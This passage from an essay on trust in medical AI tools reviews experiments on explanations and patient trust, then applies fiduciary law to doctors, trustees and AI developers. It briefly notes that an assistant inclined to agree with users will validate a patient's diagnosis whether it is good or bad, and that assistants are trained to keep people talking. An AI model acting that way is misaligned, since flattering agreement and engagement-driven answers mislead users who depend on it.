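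The studies also differ in when they measured trust. A rating given just before a decision, by someone who has just learned whether the tool was right last time, should predict behaviour better than a questionnaire at the end of the study. A hospital's yearly survey of its doctors is closer to the end-of-study questionnaire.

### Warnings about limits and bias

Developers could also try to calibrate trust by telling users about a tool's weaknesses before they start. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment with skin lesions, all the laypeople saw the same kinds of scores and heatmaps, but their introductions to the tool differed. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

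Participants who received the warning rated individual predictions differently from those who had seen no examples, but their general trust in the system did not differ reliably once the analysis controlled for traits such as propensity to trust. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 lesions, which is not very surprising because they did not find out which predictions had been correct.

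Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of lesions, and the tool performed better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings and the introduction added 5.4%, so the two were nearly equal. The set accounted for much more of the variation in calibration, about 31% against 3%, but it can affect calibration without changing anyone's trust rating. Calibration here means the distance between a person's rating and the tool's actual performance on the set that person saw, and that performance differs between sets by design. If everyone had given a rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, people whose tool was right 70% of the time would have been perfectly calibrated, and people whose tool was right 60% of the time would have been ten points off. The set would then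 have explained all the variation in calibration despite having no effect on the ratings.

Everyone saw the heatmap, so the experiment could not test whether heatmaps help. Participants also gave only ratings, so the effect of the warning on behaviour remains unknown.

Warnings may have more effect when they come with the advice. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to estimate the calories on a plate of food from a photograph, with help from an AI agent. For each plate, participants could rely on the agent or make the estimate themselves. The agent's explanations stressed honesty about its abilities, transparency about how it reached its decisions, or fairness, meaning openness about possible bias in its data or algorithms. The researchers counted trust as appropriate when a participant's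 belief about the agent's trustworthiness matched its actual performance.

Participants reached appropriate trust more often with the explanations about bias than with either of the others, but their reported trust grew most, and recovered best, with the explanations about honesty. So a developer who chose between these explanations by asking users how much they trusted the agent would have picked the wrong one. The result may not hold for doctors, because the stakes were low and most people have only a rough idea of how well they can count calories, whereas doctors have years of feedback on their own work.

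### Advisers that share the user's values

All these experiments depend on there being a right answer. People also seek advice on questions with no answer that an experimenter could check, such as whether to take a promotion that would leave less time for their children. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examines what people want from an AI adviser in such cases, and whether they care more about its conclusion or its reasons.

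The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a standard questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three advisers. For someone who cares more about friends than achievement, one dilemma was whether to go to a friend's party or stay at home to prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the party because it would show care for the friend. Another also recommended it, but because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, saying that a lasting friendship does not require overextending oneself.

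Asked which adviser they would want to consult, 40% of the time participants chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what they were inclined to do. They chose the adviser that shared both their values and their inclination 31% of the time, and the one that shared their inclination but not their values 29% of the time. Random choice would have given each about 33%. People may like to hear the case against their own inclination from someone who cares about the same things.

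That preference did not last when the advisers were given more to do. When asked about new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, participants moved towards the adviser that matched them in both respects, and no adviser had a clear lead. Participants also refused all three advisers more often, in 12% of cases when an adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Those with stronger values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

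The choices were hypothetical. The experimenters also inferred from the questionnaire what each participant would favour instead of asking them, so some people who chose the "opposite" advice may have agreed with it. The drafting tasks differed from the others, although the comparison between consulting and acting used the same six situations. The experiment measured which adviser people chose, not whether they followed its advice, so it cannot show whether shared reasons make people accept bad recommendations.

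Experiments that measure only accuracy still miss differences in the reasons given for advice. They would score a recommendation to delay surgery the same way whether the stated reason was the patient's blood thinners or the cost to the clinic.

### Why the results conflict

Early studies of clinicians disagreed about whether explanations raise trust. A 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, covering work published up to March 2023, found that only ten of 778 articles measured how explanations affected the trust of practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies, made no significant difference in three, and could raise or lower it in two. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could lower it. These counts cover only the level of trust, and they are a crude summary because one of the five favourable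 studies had 295 physicians and another had ten, and all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

Two scoping reviews, which map a field without pooling its results, look more directly at whether trust matches performance. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust was in line with the AI system's competence. Relevant explanations, signals of confidence and feedback on performance seemed to help. One of the studies varied whether the advice was correct, and found that clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But over-reliance appeared in three of the 11, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

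*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compares the effects of clinicians' attitudes to AI, their expertise, the presence of explanations, and whether the AI system was correct. Prior attitudes and correctness had the most consistent effects. Only five of its studies measured performance, decisions and attitudes together, so most cannot show why an explanation worked or failed.

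Differences in whether the user or the tool was more accurate explain some of the conflict. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists scored about 64% alone and their tool scored 79%, so an explanation that only made the advice more persuasive would probably have raised their accuracy. In *Adjust for Trust*, the doctors scored 74% and their tool 71%. Persuasion would be expected to lower their accuracy slightly, which may be why they became less accurate when they saw a supporting argument every time. The same explanation could therefore appear to succeed in one experiment and fail in the other without helping users judge the advice in either.

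Expertise also affects how much an explanation helps. Küper and colleagues mention two experiments on skin lesions. In one, AI support made clinicians more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. In the other, medical students learned from the explanations which features to look at, and their performance improved. A student can learn from an explanation that only repeats what an experienced dermatologist has already seen. The dermatologist may gain more from an explanation that shows where the tool's assessment of the lesion differs from hers.

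Experimenters also use "explanation" to mean very different things. The counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* gave users reasons to doubt the advice, while the highlighted facts in Spillner and colleagues' experiment gave them only reasons to accept it. The first helped and the second did not, but these results hardly contradict each other, and averaging them would not accurately describe the effect of either kind of explanation.

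Whether users could detect the errors at all may matter most. Küper and colleagues' tool misclassified five lesions chosen at random, and its stated confidence was also random, so a dermatologist could catch the errors only by judging the lesions herself. The simulated tool in the doctors' experiment also erred at random, but it displayed an accurate confidence score in every case. When the score was 55%, the tool was wrong nearly half the time, which gave an attentive doctor a reason to hesitate before she read any explanation. A real tool may fail in ways that an explanation can reveal, as when a heatmap highlights an ink ring. Simulated errors rarely have such causes, so experiments with simulated tools probably underestimate what a good explanation could do. They may also underestimate the harm from a bad one, because real explanations can be wrong in ways that no experimenter has planned.

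### What the findings say about the three attitudes

The trust scores in these experiments mostly measure reliance as an attitude, whatever the researchers call it. *Adjust for Trust* explicitly limits itself to trust in a tool's performance. Spillner and colleagues used statements about reliability and technical competence, and left out the original questionnaire's section on personal attachment. A dermatologist who agrees with "I believe in the system" might mean more than that the tool is usually right, but nothing in the experiment gave her reason to. The results on propensity to trust, warnings about limits, and trust after explanations therefore show what makes people more or less willing to count on a tool's competence.

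The figures for switching, agreement and acceptance measure behaviour. The 26% and 8% from the doctors' experiment relate doctors' decisions to an attitude they reported beforehand, but that attitude is only confidence in a tool's help with one kind of task.

None of the experiments measures specific trust, though two come close. Mehrotra and colleagues start from a well-known model in which people trust others for their ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence, a willingness to do good to the particular person doing the trusting, is the closest to specific trust. The researchers study integrity instead, because benevolence depends on a bond that grows over time and most dealings with AI agents are short. An agent that admits to possible bias gives its user useful information, but it gives the same information to everyone who looks at the same plate.

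The advisers in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* did adapt to the individual, because each participant's values determined which reasons the advisers gave. That is part of what a patient wants when he counts on his dermatologist to consider his brother's death. But the participants had nothing at stake, did not know that the replies reflected their questionnaires, and could not hold an adviser accountable if the advice turned out badly. They grew more reluctant to let an adviser act for them, which suggests that sharing someone's values is not enough to earn the kind of trust the patient places in his dermatologist. No one took part in these experiments as a patient whose doctor uses AI, or in any other role that would allow that kind of trust.

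## What professionals owe people who trust them

The patient with the mole cannot check most of what his dermatologist does. He doesn't know whether she gave his blood thinners enough weight, and he could hardly have written a contract covering every decision she might face. The law treats some relationships of this sort as fiduciary, from the Latin for trust. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes a fiduciary relation as one in which one party exercises discretionary judgement over interests central to another's welfare, and the other cannot adequately protect himself.

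### The fiduciary relation

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons why the law imposes special duties on the stronger party. The first is that clients are vulnerable. Nobody can master every profession, so people trust lawyers with their secrets and doctors with their bodies, and an expert can then do harm that the client won't detect. The second reason is economic. A client cannot specify in a contract what the expert should do in every situation, because that would take the expertise he is paying for. The law therefore holds the expert to broad duties and lets a court review her conduct afterwards.

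The main duties are loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the other person's interests before one's own. Brown (2025), in *AI and trusteeship*, uses the 1726 English case *Keech v Sandford* to show how strict this duty can be. A trustee (someone who manages property for another's benefit) held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over his profits, even though the child could not have had the lease. Care means bringing reasonable skill and knowledge to the task, and English law holds professional trustees to a higher standard than amateurs.

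Some roles carry fiduciary duties automatically, including those of trustee, company director and lawyer. In other cases, a court looks at whether one party undertook to act for the other, and whether the other reasonably relied on that undertaking. Power over someone's interests is not enough by itself. Lange points out that employers have such power over their employees without being fiduciaries. In the United States, registered investment advisers are fiduciaries, while stockbrokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers follow a separate "best interest" rule.

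### Doctors and fiduciary law

Benthall and Shekman include health providers among the professionals with fiduciary duties, but courts disagree about doctors. In *McInerney v MacDonald* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada gave a patient access to her medical file partly because it considered the doctor-patient relationship fiduciary. Four years later, in *Breen v Williams*, the High Court of Australia held that another patient had no fiduciary right to see hers. Other countries regulate doctors' duties by statute. Article 1219 of China's Civil Code, described in Zhang's *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026), requires medical staff to explain a patient's condition and treatment, whether or not the relationship is considered fiduciary.

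The moral claim that medicine rests on a relationship of this kind does not depend on the courts. The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* uses "healing relationship" to describe medicine's moral character and obligations. A dermatologist who moves from Toronto to Sydney doesn't acquire a moral right to put her own profit first, though the legal remedy available to her patients may change. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that carelessness harmed him, whereas fiduciary law can make a professional give up a secret profit even if no one was harmed.

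The duties of care and loyalty correspond roughly to reliance and specific trust. A patient who relies on his dermatologist counts on her care, and one who gives her specific trust also counts on her loyalty. General trust has no counterpart in law, because a fiduciary's duties cover only what she undertook to do.

### From the patient to the tool

The patient trusts the dermatologist, and she relies on the tool's score. He may not know that the tool exists, so his trust in her need not extend to it. If he learned of the tool and disliked it, he could ask her to ignore it and still trust her without contradicting himself.

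In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) agree with Hatherley that AI systems cannot be objects of trust, so the patient's trust cannot pass to the tool. A patient can reasonably consider a particular doctor's *use* of a tool trustworthy, but this depends on the doctor and the setting. They also observe that people can trust someone even while delegating nothing to them. For example, a patient may go on trusting his dermatologist through years without skin trouble. In their view, reliance on a tool ends when the person stops using it.

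Buhr and colleagues are most concerned about a "reliability gap", which arises when a system is so opaque that neither doctor nor patient can verify its reliability. The patient then has to treat the doctor as a substitute for the missing evidence. They discuss the use of AI to detect melanoma, predict Alzheimer's dementia, and provide psychotherapy through a chatbot. They argue that more autonomous and opaque systems make trust in the doctor more important and increase the risk of overburdening her.

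In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 86.2% of patients said they trusted health care institutions, while 49% reported little or no familiarity with AI. The study's interviews suggested that patients trusted the human expert and not the system. One patient wanted AI to remain a tool, so that there would always be a doctor in front of him.

But trusting a doctor doesn't make her tools more reliable. Suppose the hospital bought the skin-lesion tool without seeing any test results. The man may trust his dermatologist completely, but the tool will make just as many mistakes. His trust gives her a responsibility to him, but she still has no evidence that the tool works. If she uses the score anyway, his confidence in her makes things worse, because he has less reason to seek a second opinion.

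A dermatologist can't be responsible for verifying everything about an AI tool herself. Buhr and colleagues set out a matrix of questions for judging a system, such as whether its source of knowledge suits the task, whether anyone has tested it thoroughly, and whether its maker has updated it consistently. With a full clinic, she could investigate few of these herself, but she can find out whether the developer and the hospital have answered them. If nobody has tested the system thoroughly, she should leave its score out of her decision. She therefore still has a limited duty to check, and the developer and the hospital owe her the results she needs to fulfil it.

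Medical practitioners remain responsible for clinical decisions that involve AI, but the law could have assigned that responsibility differently. Brown explains that under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, insurers, software developers and manufacturers are responsible for accidents that happen while a vehicle is in self-driving mode, and the driver is not. Holding a dermatologist responsible is fair to her only if she has the time and information to disagree with the tool. If a hospital gives her two minutes per patient, she in effect has to follow the tool, yet she is still liable for the decision.

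### How patients see a doctor who uses AI

Buhr and colleagues suspect that AI may damage trust between patients and doctors. In an experiment described in AlphaGalileo's press release *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence*, more than 1,200 people saw invented advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some included a statement that the doctor used AI for administrative, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic. The researchers speculate that people fear doctors will follow AI blindly. An advertisement that mentions AI without explaining how the doctor uses it does not remove that fear.

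In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a doctor uses AI affects patients' trust. They ran two online experiments in which members of the German public imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from retinal images, and a follow-up for glaucoma. Eye doctors helped write the scenarios. Each participant read about the same kind of AI use in all four, so that they could not compare kinds and guess the study's purpose.

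In the first experiment, with 489 participants, the doctor used no AI, "descriptive" AI that highlighted features in the images, or "diagnostic" AI that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive AI and 5.00 with diagnostic AI. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, but trust was reliably lower with diagnostic AI. Many participants wrote that doctors might depend on it too much, and some wanted the doctor to form an opinion before looking at the AI's.

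The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested that suggestion. In half of the AI scenarios, the doctor looked at the images and the AI output together, and in the other half the doctor assessed the images first. The average ratings were:

| | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the provider | Neglect of the patient's uniqueness | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
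| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive AI, seen together | 5.51 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive AI, doctor first | 5.54 | 5.51 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic AI, seen together | 4.87 | 4.86 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic AI, doctor first | 5.35 | 5.36 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

Diagnostic AI lowered trust only when the doctor saw its suggestion along with the images. When the doctor judged first, the two kinds of AI no longer differed reliably on any of the four measures. Descriptive AI produced more trust in the decisions than no AI, which it had not clearly done in the first experiment.

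The third column comes closer to specific trust than anything in the experiments on explanations. Participants rated statements such as "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account." They agreed most when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis together with the images, though the difference from descriptive AI was fairly small, at 0.67 points. In the first experiment, the difference was also no longer statistically reliable when the researchers included people who had misremembered how the doctor used AI, but it remained reliable in the second.

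The scenarios don't show whether patients care that the doctor judges first or that she tells them what she thinks, because in the versions where she judged first, she also told the patient her assessment before looking at the AI's. One participant said the AI was reassuring only because the doctors had stated their diagnosis beforehand. Real patients can't tell when a doctor looked at the AI's answer, so a clinic could gain the same trust by having doctors announce a "first impression" they formed after seeing it.

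People's willingness to follow the advice varied less than their trust. In the first experiment, willingness did not differ reliably between conditions, perhaps because every scenario ended with a worrying result that called for action. A patient may doubt how his doctor reached a diagnosis of glaucoma and still take the eye drops to be safe. The scenarios didn't reveal whether the AI agreed with the doctor, a factor that affected trust in other studies.

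The participants were mostly women, many were employees studying part-time, and their average age was about 25, younger than most people with glaucoma. They also imagined doctors they didn't know. Someone who has known his doctor for twenty years may care less about when she consults a program, or may feel more let down if he finds out that she defers to one.

### Patients who consult an AI first

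Many patients now bring AI into the relationship with their doctors themselves. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used generative AI to interpret symptoms or seek health advice. They commonly used it before any diagnosis, to judge how serious a symptom was, decide whether to see a doctor, or manage it in the meantime. They also used it to prepare questions and understand what the doctor had told them.

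Ding and Wang then surveyed 546 people who had used AI for self-diagnosis and seen a health professional in the previous six months. People who rated the AI's explanations more highly also felt better able to see their symptoms in proportion, and those who felt this reported taking a more active part in consultations. People who rated the AI more highly also trusted physicians more. A one-point higher rating was associated with about 0.10 points more trust through how far the AI helped validate the doctor's diagnosis, and 0.13 points more through how well the patient understood the diagnosis, all on five-point scales.

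These results are evidence against the fear that using AI automatically makes patients distrust their doctors. But the survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, so it can't show that AI caused the trust. Someone who tends to give high ratings would rate both the AI and the doctor highly. The AI consultation and the medical visit could also have been about different illnesses. The survey's "calibrated illness appraisal" measures whether people felt they had judged their symptoms well, even if they had judged them badly.

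Even if AI raises patients' trust in doctors by validating their diagnoses, that trust may not be well founded. An assistant that tends to agree with users will validate the diagnosis a patient reports, whether it is good or bad. The doctor should therefore not take a patient's confidence as proof that he has understood. If he arrives with an AI's opinion, she can ask what he told the assistant, correct its mistakes and fill in anything he left out.

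### Knowing the tool's tested limits

Schaffernak and colleagues say there is not yet an established or regulated standard for how doctors should work with decision-support tools or tell patients about them. Older duties still apply, and trusteeship is a useful comparison because trust law has long dealt with people who get help making decisions on behalf of others.

The duty of care requires a professional to know what her tools can do. Under the Trustee Act 2000, trustees in England and Wales must show reasonable care and skill, and the standard takes account of any special knowledge they have or claim to have. Brown advises trustees to consider whether an AI system is suitable, reliable and transparent before using it. The equivalent for the dermatologist is to read the tool's label and check whether it covers her patient.

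She also has to adjust the score for her own clinic. If she tells the man that his chance of cancer is 80% when it is about 46%, as in the earlier example, she has misinformed him about the fact that matters most to his decision, even though she reported the tool's output correctly.

Blackman and Veerapen reject the claim that a doctor cannot exercise due diligence with a tool that nobody can explain. They compare such tools with clinical practice guidelines. A doctor who follows a guideline usually hasn't reanalysed the trials behind it, but she can ask whether her patient resembles the people in those trials. She can do the same with a tool if the developer discloses whose data it was trained and tested on. The comparison works only where that information exists, so the doctor needs the developer's disclosure to do her duty.

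### Judging independently

Trustees once could not delegate any of their functions. English law now lets them appoint agents for many tasks, but it assumes that the agent is a legal person who can bear responsibility. Brown concludes that AI may perform "operational" tasks for a trustee, such as keeping records or calculating shares, but that the trustee must make any discretionary decisions. For example, trustees selling property must normally seek the best price, but they may sometimes refuse the highest offer, perhaps because the bidder is in financial difficulty, even though software that ranks offers by price would recommend accepting it.

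This distinction resembles the one Schaffernak and colleagues' participants drew between descriptive and diagnostic AI, and neither is sharp. A program that only highlights parts of a retinal image still influences the diagnosis, because a hurried doctor may not look at the parts it leaves unmarked. A trustee's program that shortlists ten investments has already excluded thousands. A professional who wants to keep the discretion therefore has to sometimes look at what the program left out.

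A professional's independent judgement is valuable because it can catch cases the tool misses. Suppose the dermatologist alone would miss 20 of 100 melanomas and the tool would miss ten. If their mistakes were unrelated and she removed every mole that either of them found suspicious, the clinic would miss only two. If she deferred to the tool whenever they disagreed, the clinic would miss ten, the same as with the tool alone. The real benefit of keeping her own opinion would be smaller than this example suggests, because some melanomas are hard for both to recognise, and the clinic would remove more benign moles.

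Patients therefore have good reason to prefer doctors who make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, but the conflicting experiments described earlier suggest that this order doesn't guarantee independence. A hospital that adopts it for its patients' sake should record the first judgements and check whether doctors keep the correct ones after seeing the advice.

The EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and disregard their output. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A diagnostic tool generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending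 law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the category under which the Act placed medical devices.

Until then, European doctors and trustees have to rely on their existing duties. Even afterwards, a dermatologist could comply with the Act by having the authority to override the tool and never overriding it, but her duty to the patient is to override it when his case calls for it.

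### Disclosing AI use and explaining the decision

Whether a doctor must tell patients about AI depends partly on what the law already requires her to tell them. Zhang explains that Chinese law requires doctors always to explain the patient's condition and the treatment. For surgery and for special examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's explicit consent. A court judges the explanation by whether the patient received the information that mattered to his decision. In one case, muscle damage from the removal of a fatty lump left a patient with a drooping eyelid. The operation was medically appropriate, but the hospital had not clearly warned of this risk, and the court found that the patient had lost the chance to decide whether to take it.

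Zhang recommends using the test from the Australian case *Rogers* to decide which information matters. The doctor has to volunteer what an average patient would find important, and also respond to what is important to this one. By that test, the dermatologist need not always mention the tool. If she had already decided to remove the mole and the score only confirmed her decision, the tool made no difference to the man's choice. If she would have waited without the score, it is the reason for the operation, and he needs to know this to decide whether to accept it. In either case, she owes him a truthful answer if he asks whether a computer was involved.

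Trustees have no equivalent duty. Brown cites *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), which confirmed that trustees need not give reasons for their decisions, though they must keep accounts and show them to beneficiaries. The difference makes sense because a patient has to agree to surgery, whereas a beneficiary doesn't normally have to agree to a trustee's decision. Calling doctors fiduciaries would therefore not settle what they must disclose.

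Patients may trust a doctor somewhat less after she discloses that she uses AI, as the experiment with the advertisements suggests. According to Patient Care Online (2025), the researchers advise doctors to explain why they use AI and how it may benefit the patient. This is sensible advice, but an explanation that mentions only benefits would be promotion. Zhang warns that doctors can also misuse disclosure to protect themselves, telling patients more and more about AI until the patients become anxious and consent becomes a formality. Both mistakes come from treating disclosure as something done for the doctor's benefit. Doctors have a duty to disclose because patients need the information to make a decision, and that duty still applies if patients trust them a little less afterwards.

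The explanation must also be one that the patient can use. The dermatologist can explain why she recommends surgery even if she cannot explain the score. The manufacturer can explain how it built the tool, but it knows nothing about the man or his brother. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* suggests that when an AI system recommends a diagnosis, the duty to explain would seem to move from the doctor to the system or its manufacturer, but this confuses the system's score with the doctor's decision.

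Doctors already explain decisions despite gaps in their knowledge. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque tools with idiopathic diagnoses, in which the cause is unknown, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Patients can consent to treatment in these cases if they understand its likely benefits and harms. The dermatologist could give the man enough information to decide without a heatmap. She could tell him that the mole worried her before she used the program, that the program also rated it as suspicious, and that about half of such moles in her clinic turn out to be cancer. She could then explain how she would manage his blood thinners during surgery and the risks of waiting three months.

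### Avoiding conflicts of interest

A professional's duty of loyalty covers how they choose and set up a tool, as well as the decisions they make with it. Brown imagines an AI system that recommends investing a trust's money in a company in which the trustee owns shares. The system may not detect the conflict, but the trustee remains accountable for it. Similarly, a dermatologist who owned shares in the skin-lesion tool's maker would have a reason to use the tool when a biopsy would be better. A clinic that earned a fee for each mole it removed would have a reason to set a low threshold for surgery.

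Patients can rarely detect such conflicts, because each recommendation may look reasonable. If the clinic sets its threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.4, it will operate on more people and truthfully tell each of them that his score was above the threshold. Lange describes a rule from fiduciary law that requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict if possible. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't influence her judgement, and if she can't do that either, she must stop the activity. The dermatologist could sell her shares, and the clinic could let doctors with no stake in its income choose the threshold.

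### Makers as fiduciaries

The dermatologist's duties depend on information and design choices that only the tool's maker controls. According to a Council of Europe report, it remains unclear whether developers and manufacturers of AI systems will have to follow the same professional standards as doctors. On the discretionary account described earlier, makers who invite people to use a tool take on an obligation to see that it does its job. Lange argues that some makers owe their users much more, including loyalty.

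Lange's argument is about AI assistants that people return to for weeks or months, for advice, support or companionship. Developers control how such an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users can't inspect these choices or protect themselves from them, and they come to depend on the developer as they share more about themselves. In Lange's view, the developer becomes a fiduciary by in effect undertaking to act in the user's interest; control and dependence alone would not be enough. The developer does this by designing an assistant that expresses concern and constancy, and so presents itself as acting for the user and encourages the user to rely on it. Lange adds that fiduciary law typically recognises such undertakings even if the written contract disclaims them.

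This is a good answer to the problem raised earlier in the case of the dying man and his assistant. An automatic "I'm here for you" is no evidence that anyone will help him, but it may still give him a claim on the company that chose to have the assistant write it. Lange's duty of candour would require the company to have the assistant promise only what the company can sustain, and to give notice before changing the assistant in important ways. Lange's duty of good faith would require any changes to serve purposes consistent with the relationship. If the company withdrew the assistant overnight to save money, the man could say that it had wronged him.

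A duty of loyalty would affect companies most. Lange distinguishes three kinds of signal. Developers may freely pursue signals that track benefit to users. Measures of satisfaction track that benefit imperfectly, and measures of engagement tied to revenue create a real conflict of interest. A developer that trains an assistant to keep people talking has a stake in every answer the assistant gives. Lange thinks this breaches loyalty even if no user is harmed, just as the trustee in *Keech* did wrong though the child lost nothing. Developers could separate the teams responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and submit their training to independent review. If these measures don't neutralise the conflict, developers must stop training assistants to keep people talking.

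The duty of care would also require developers to look for harm that users cannot see. Someone prone to delusions may find each conversation reassuring while his grip on reality weakens over months, and only the developer has the data to notice such patterns across many users. Lange concedes that this duty gives the developer more power, because the developer has to observe people more closely to protect them.

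Lange cites Khan and Pozen, who object to fiduciary duties for technology companies in general because the companies have structural conflicts of interest, the duties are difficult to enforce at scale, and the fiduciary label may displace stronger regulation. Lange replies by limiting his proposal to extended relationships and to how companies organise themselves, and by offering it as a supplement to regulation. This answers the objection about regulation better than the one about conflicts of interest. If a company's income depends on engagement, separating its teams may not stop managers from favouring whatever earns more.

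It is also unclear how much an assistant's manner can commit its maker to. A hotel that trains its receptionists to sound pleased to see guests has not undertaken to put the guests' welfare before its profits. Lange can reply that an assistant invites far more personal disclosure than a receptionist does. But he holds that fiduciary status is all or nothing, and that a general-purpose assistant used for months can meet the threshold through ordinary use. Someone who has shared his diet and family commitments to get dinner recipes would then have a fiduciary, though one with less demanding duties. The argument is much more convincing for a companion or a source of medical advice, where the user is vulnerable and the design encourages dependence.

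Fiduciary duty doesn't extend to the skin-lesion classifier. The patient never uses it and has no relationship with it, and it isn't presented as acting for him. Its maker owes him and his dermatologist honest testing, and the law can enforce that through product safety and liability rules without treating the maker as a fiduciary.

### Tools as fiduciaries

Benthall and Shekman ask how to build AI systems that uphold the fiduciary duties people and organisations already have. They call such a system "Fiduciary AI", and the duties still belong to whoever operates it. In their six-step procedure, the designer first identifies the context and its legal rules, then the people to whom the operator owes duties, and then those people's best interests. If there are several such people, the designer must decide how to combine their interests. The last two steps are to make the system loyal, by aligning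 it with those interests, and careful, by following the field's standards of good practice.

Suppose a hospital wanted a program to recommend treatment for moles and schedule operations. The designer would first identify the context as medicine, where confidentiality and informed consent apply. Second, the designer would identify whom the program should serve, which would rule out the hospital, though it is the customer. Third, the designer would identify the patient's interests, of which the chance of cancer is only one. Fourth, the designer would weigh those interests against other patients', since two patients may compete for Friday's operating slot. For this, Benthall and Shekman take a rule of impartiality from trust law, under which a fiduciary need not treat everyone equally but must not let self-interest or favouritism decide between them. The designer would choose what the program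 should optimise only after these steps.

The order of the steps is the most useful part of the proposal, because it makes designers decide whom a system serves before they build it. The third step is the hardest. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a system might learn a representation of people's best interests from data, but what people click on or choose when tired may differ from what is good for them. A program could perfectly follow a mistaken picture of the patient, so someone who knows him would still have to notice the mistake.

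Brown discusses three legal scholars who go further and ask whether the AI itself could be a fiduciary. Zhaoyi Li, in "Artificial Fiduciaries", argues that AI may one day take on fiduciary obligations in running companies. She accepts that its reasoning is often opaque and that a board might defer to it as a "superdirector", and she insists on keeping a human in the loop. Anselmo Reyes thinks AI, assisted by human "protectors", could become an acceptable trustee for some trusts and be more consistent and less expensive than a person. Aleksei Gudkov compares AI to a "quasi-person" with which people could choose to form fiduciary relationships.

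Brown objects that AI has no legal personality and that trusteeship requires human conscience and judgement. The first objection describes current law, which a legislature could change. Companies are legal persons, and banks have served as trustees for generations, though nobody thinks a bank has a conscience apart from the people who run it.

Brown supports the second objection with cases such as *Lloyds Bank v Duker*. A man left shares in a company that owned a hotel, and his wife was entitled to 46/80 of them (57.5%). When she died, her heir asked the trustees to transfer that portion to him. He had calculated the portion correctly, but a majority holding brings control of the company, so each of his shares would have been worth more than those left for the other beneficiaries. The court had the shares sold so that everyone would receive a fair part of the money. Brown believes AI can't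 yet make such distinctions, but he offers no test of this, and a language model trained on the case might well identify the value of control. The objection also becomes weaker as AI improves, because it depends on what AI can't yet do.

Who answers for a mistake is a more lasting question. In *Learoyd v Whiteley* (1887), the House of Lords made trustees who had invested imprudently repay the loss. A program has no money to repay a loss, and losing reputation or income would not matter to it. A legislature could give it a fund or require insurance, as it does for drivers. That would compensate the beneficiaries, but they would still need somebody to investigate the loss, decide whether to replace the program, and explain what went wrong. Li's human in the loop and Reyes's protectors would have to do that work, which is much of what trustees do now. If the law called the program the trustee,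 those people could more easily claim that the decisions were not theirs.
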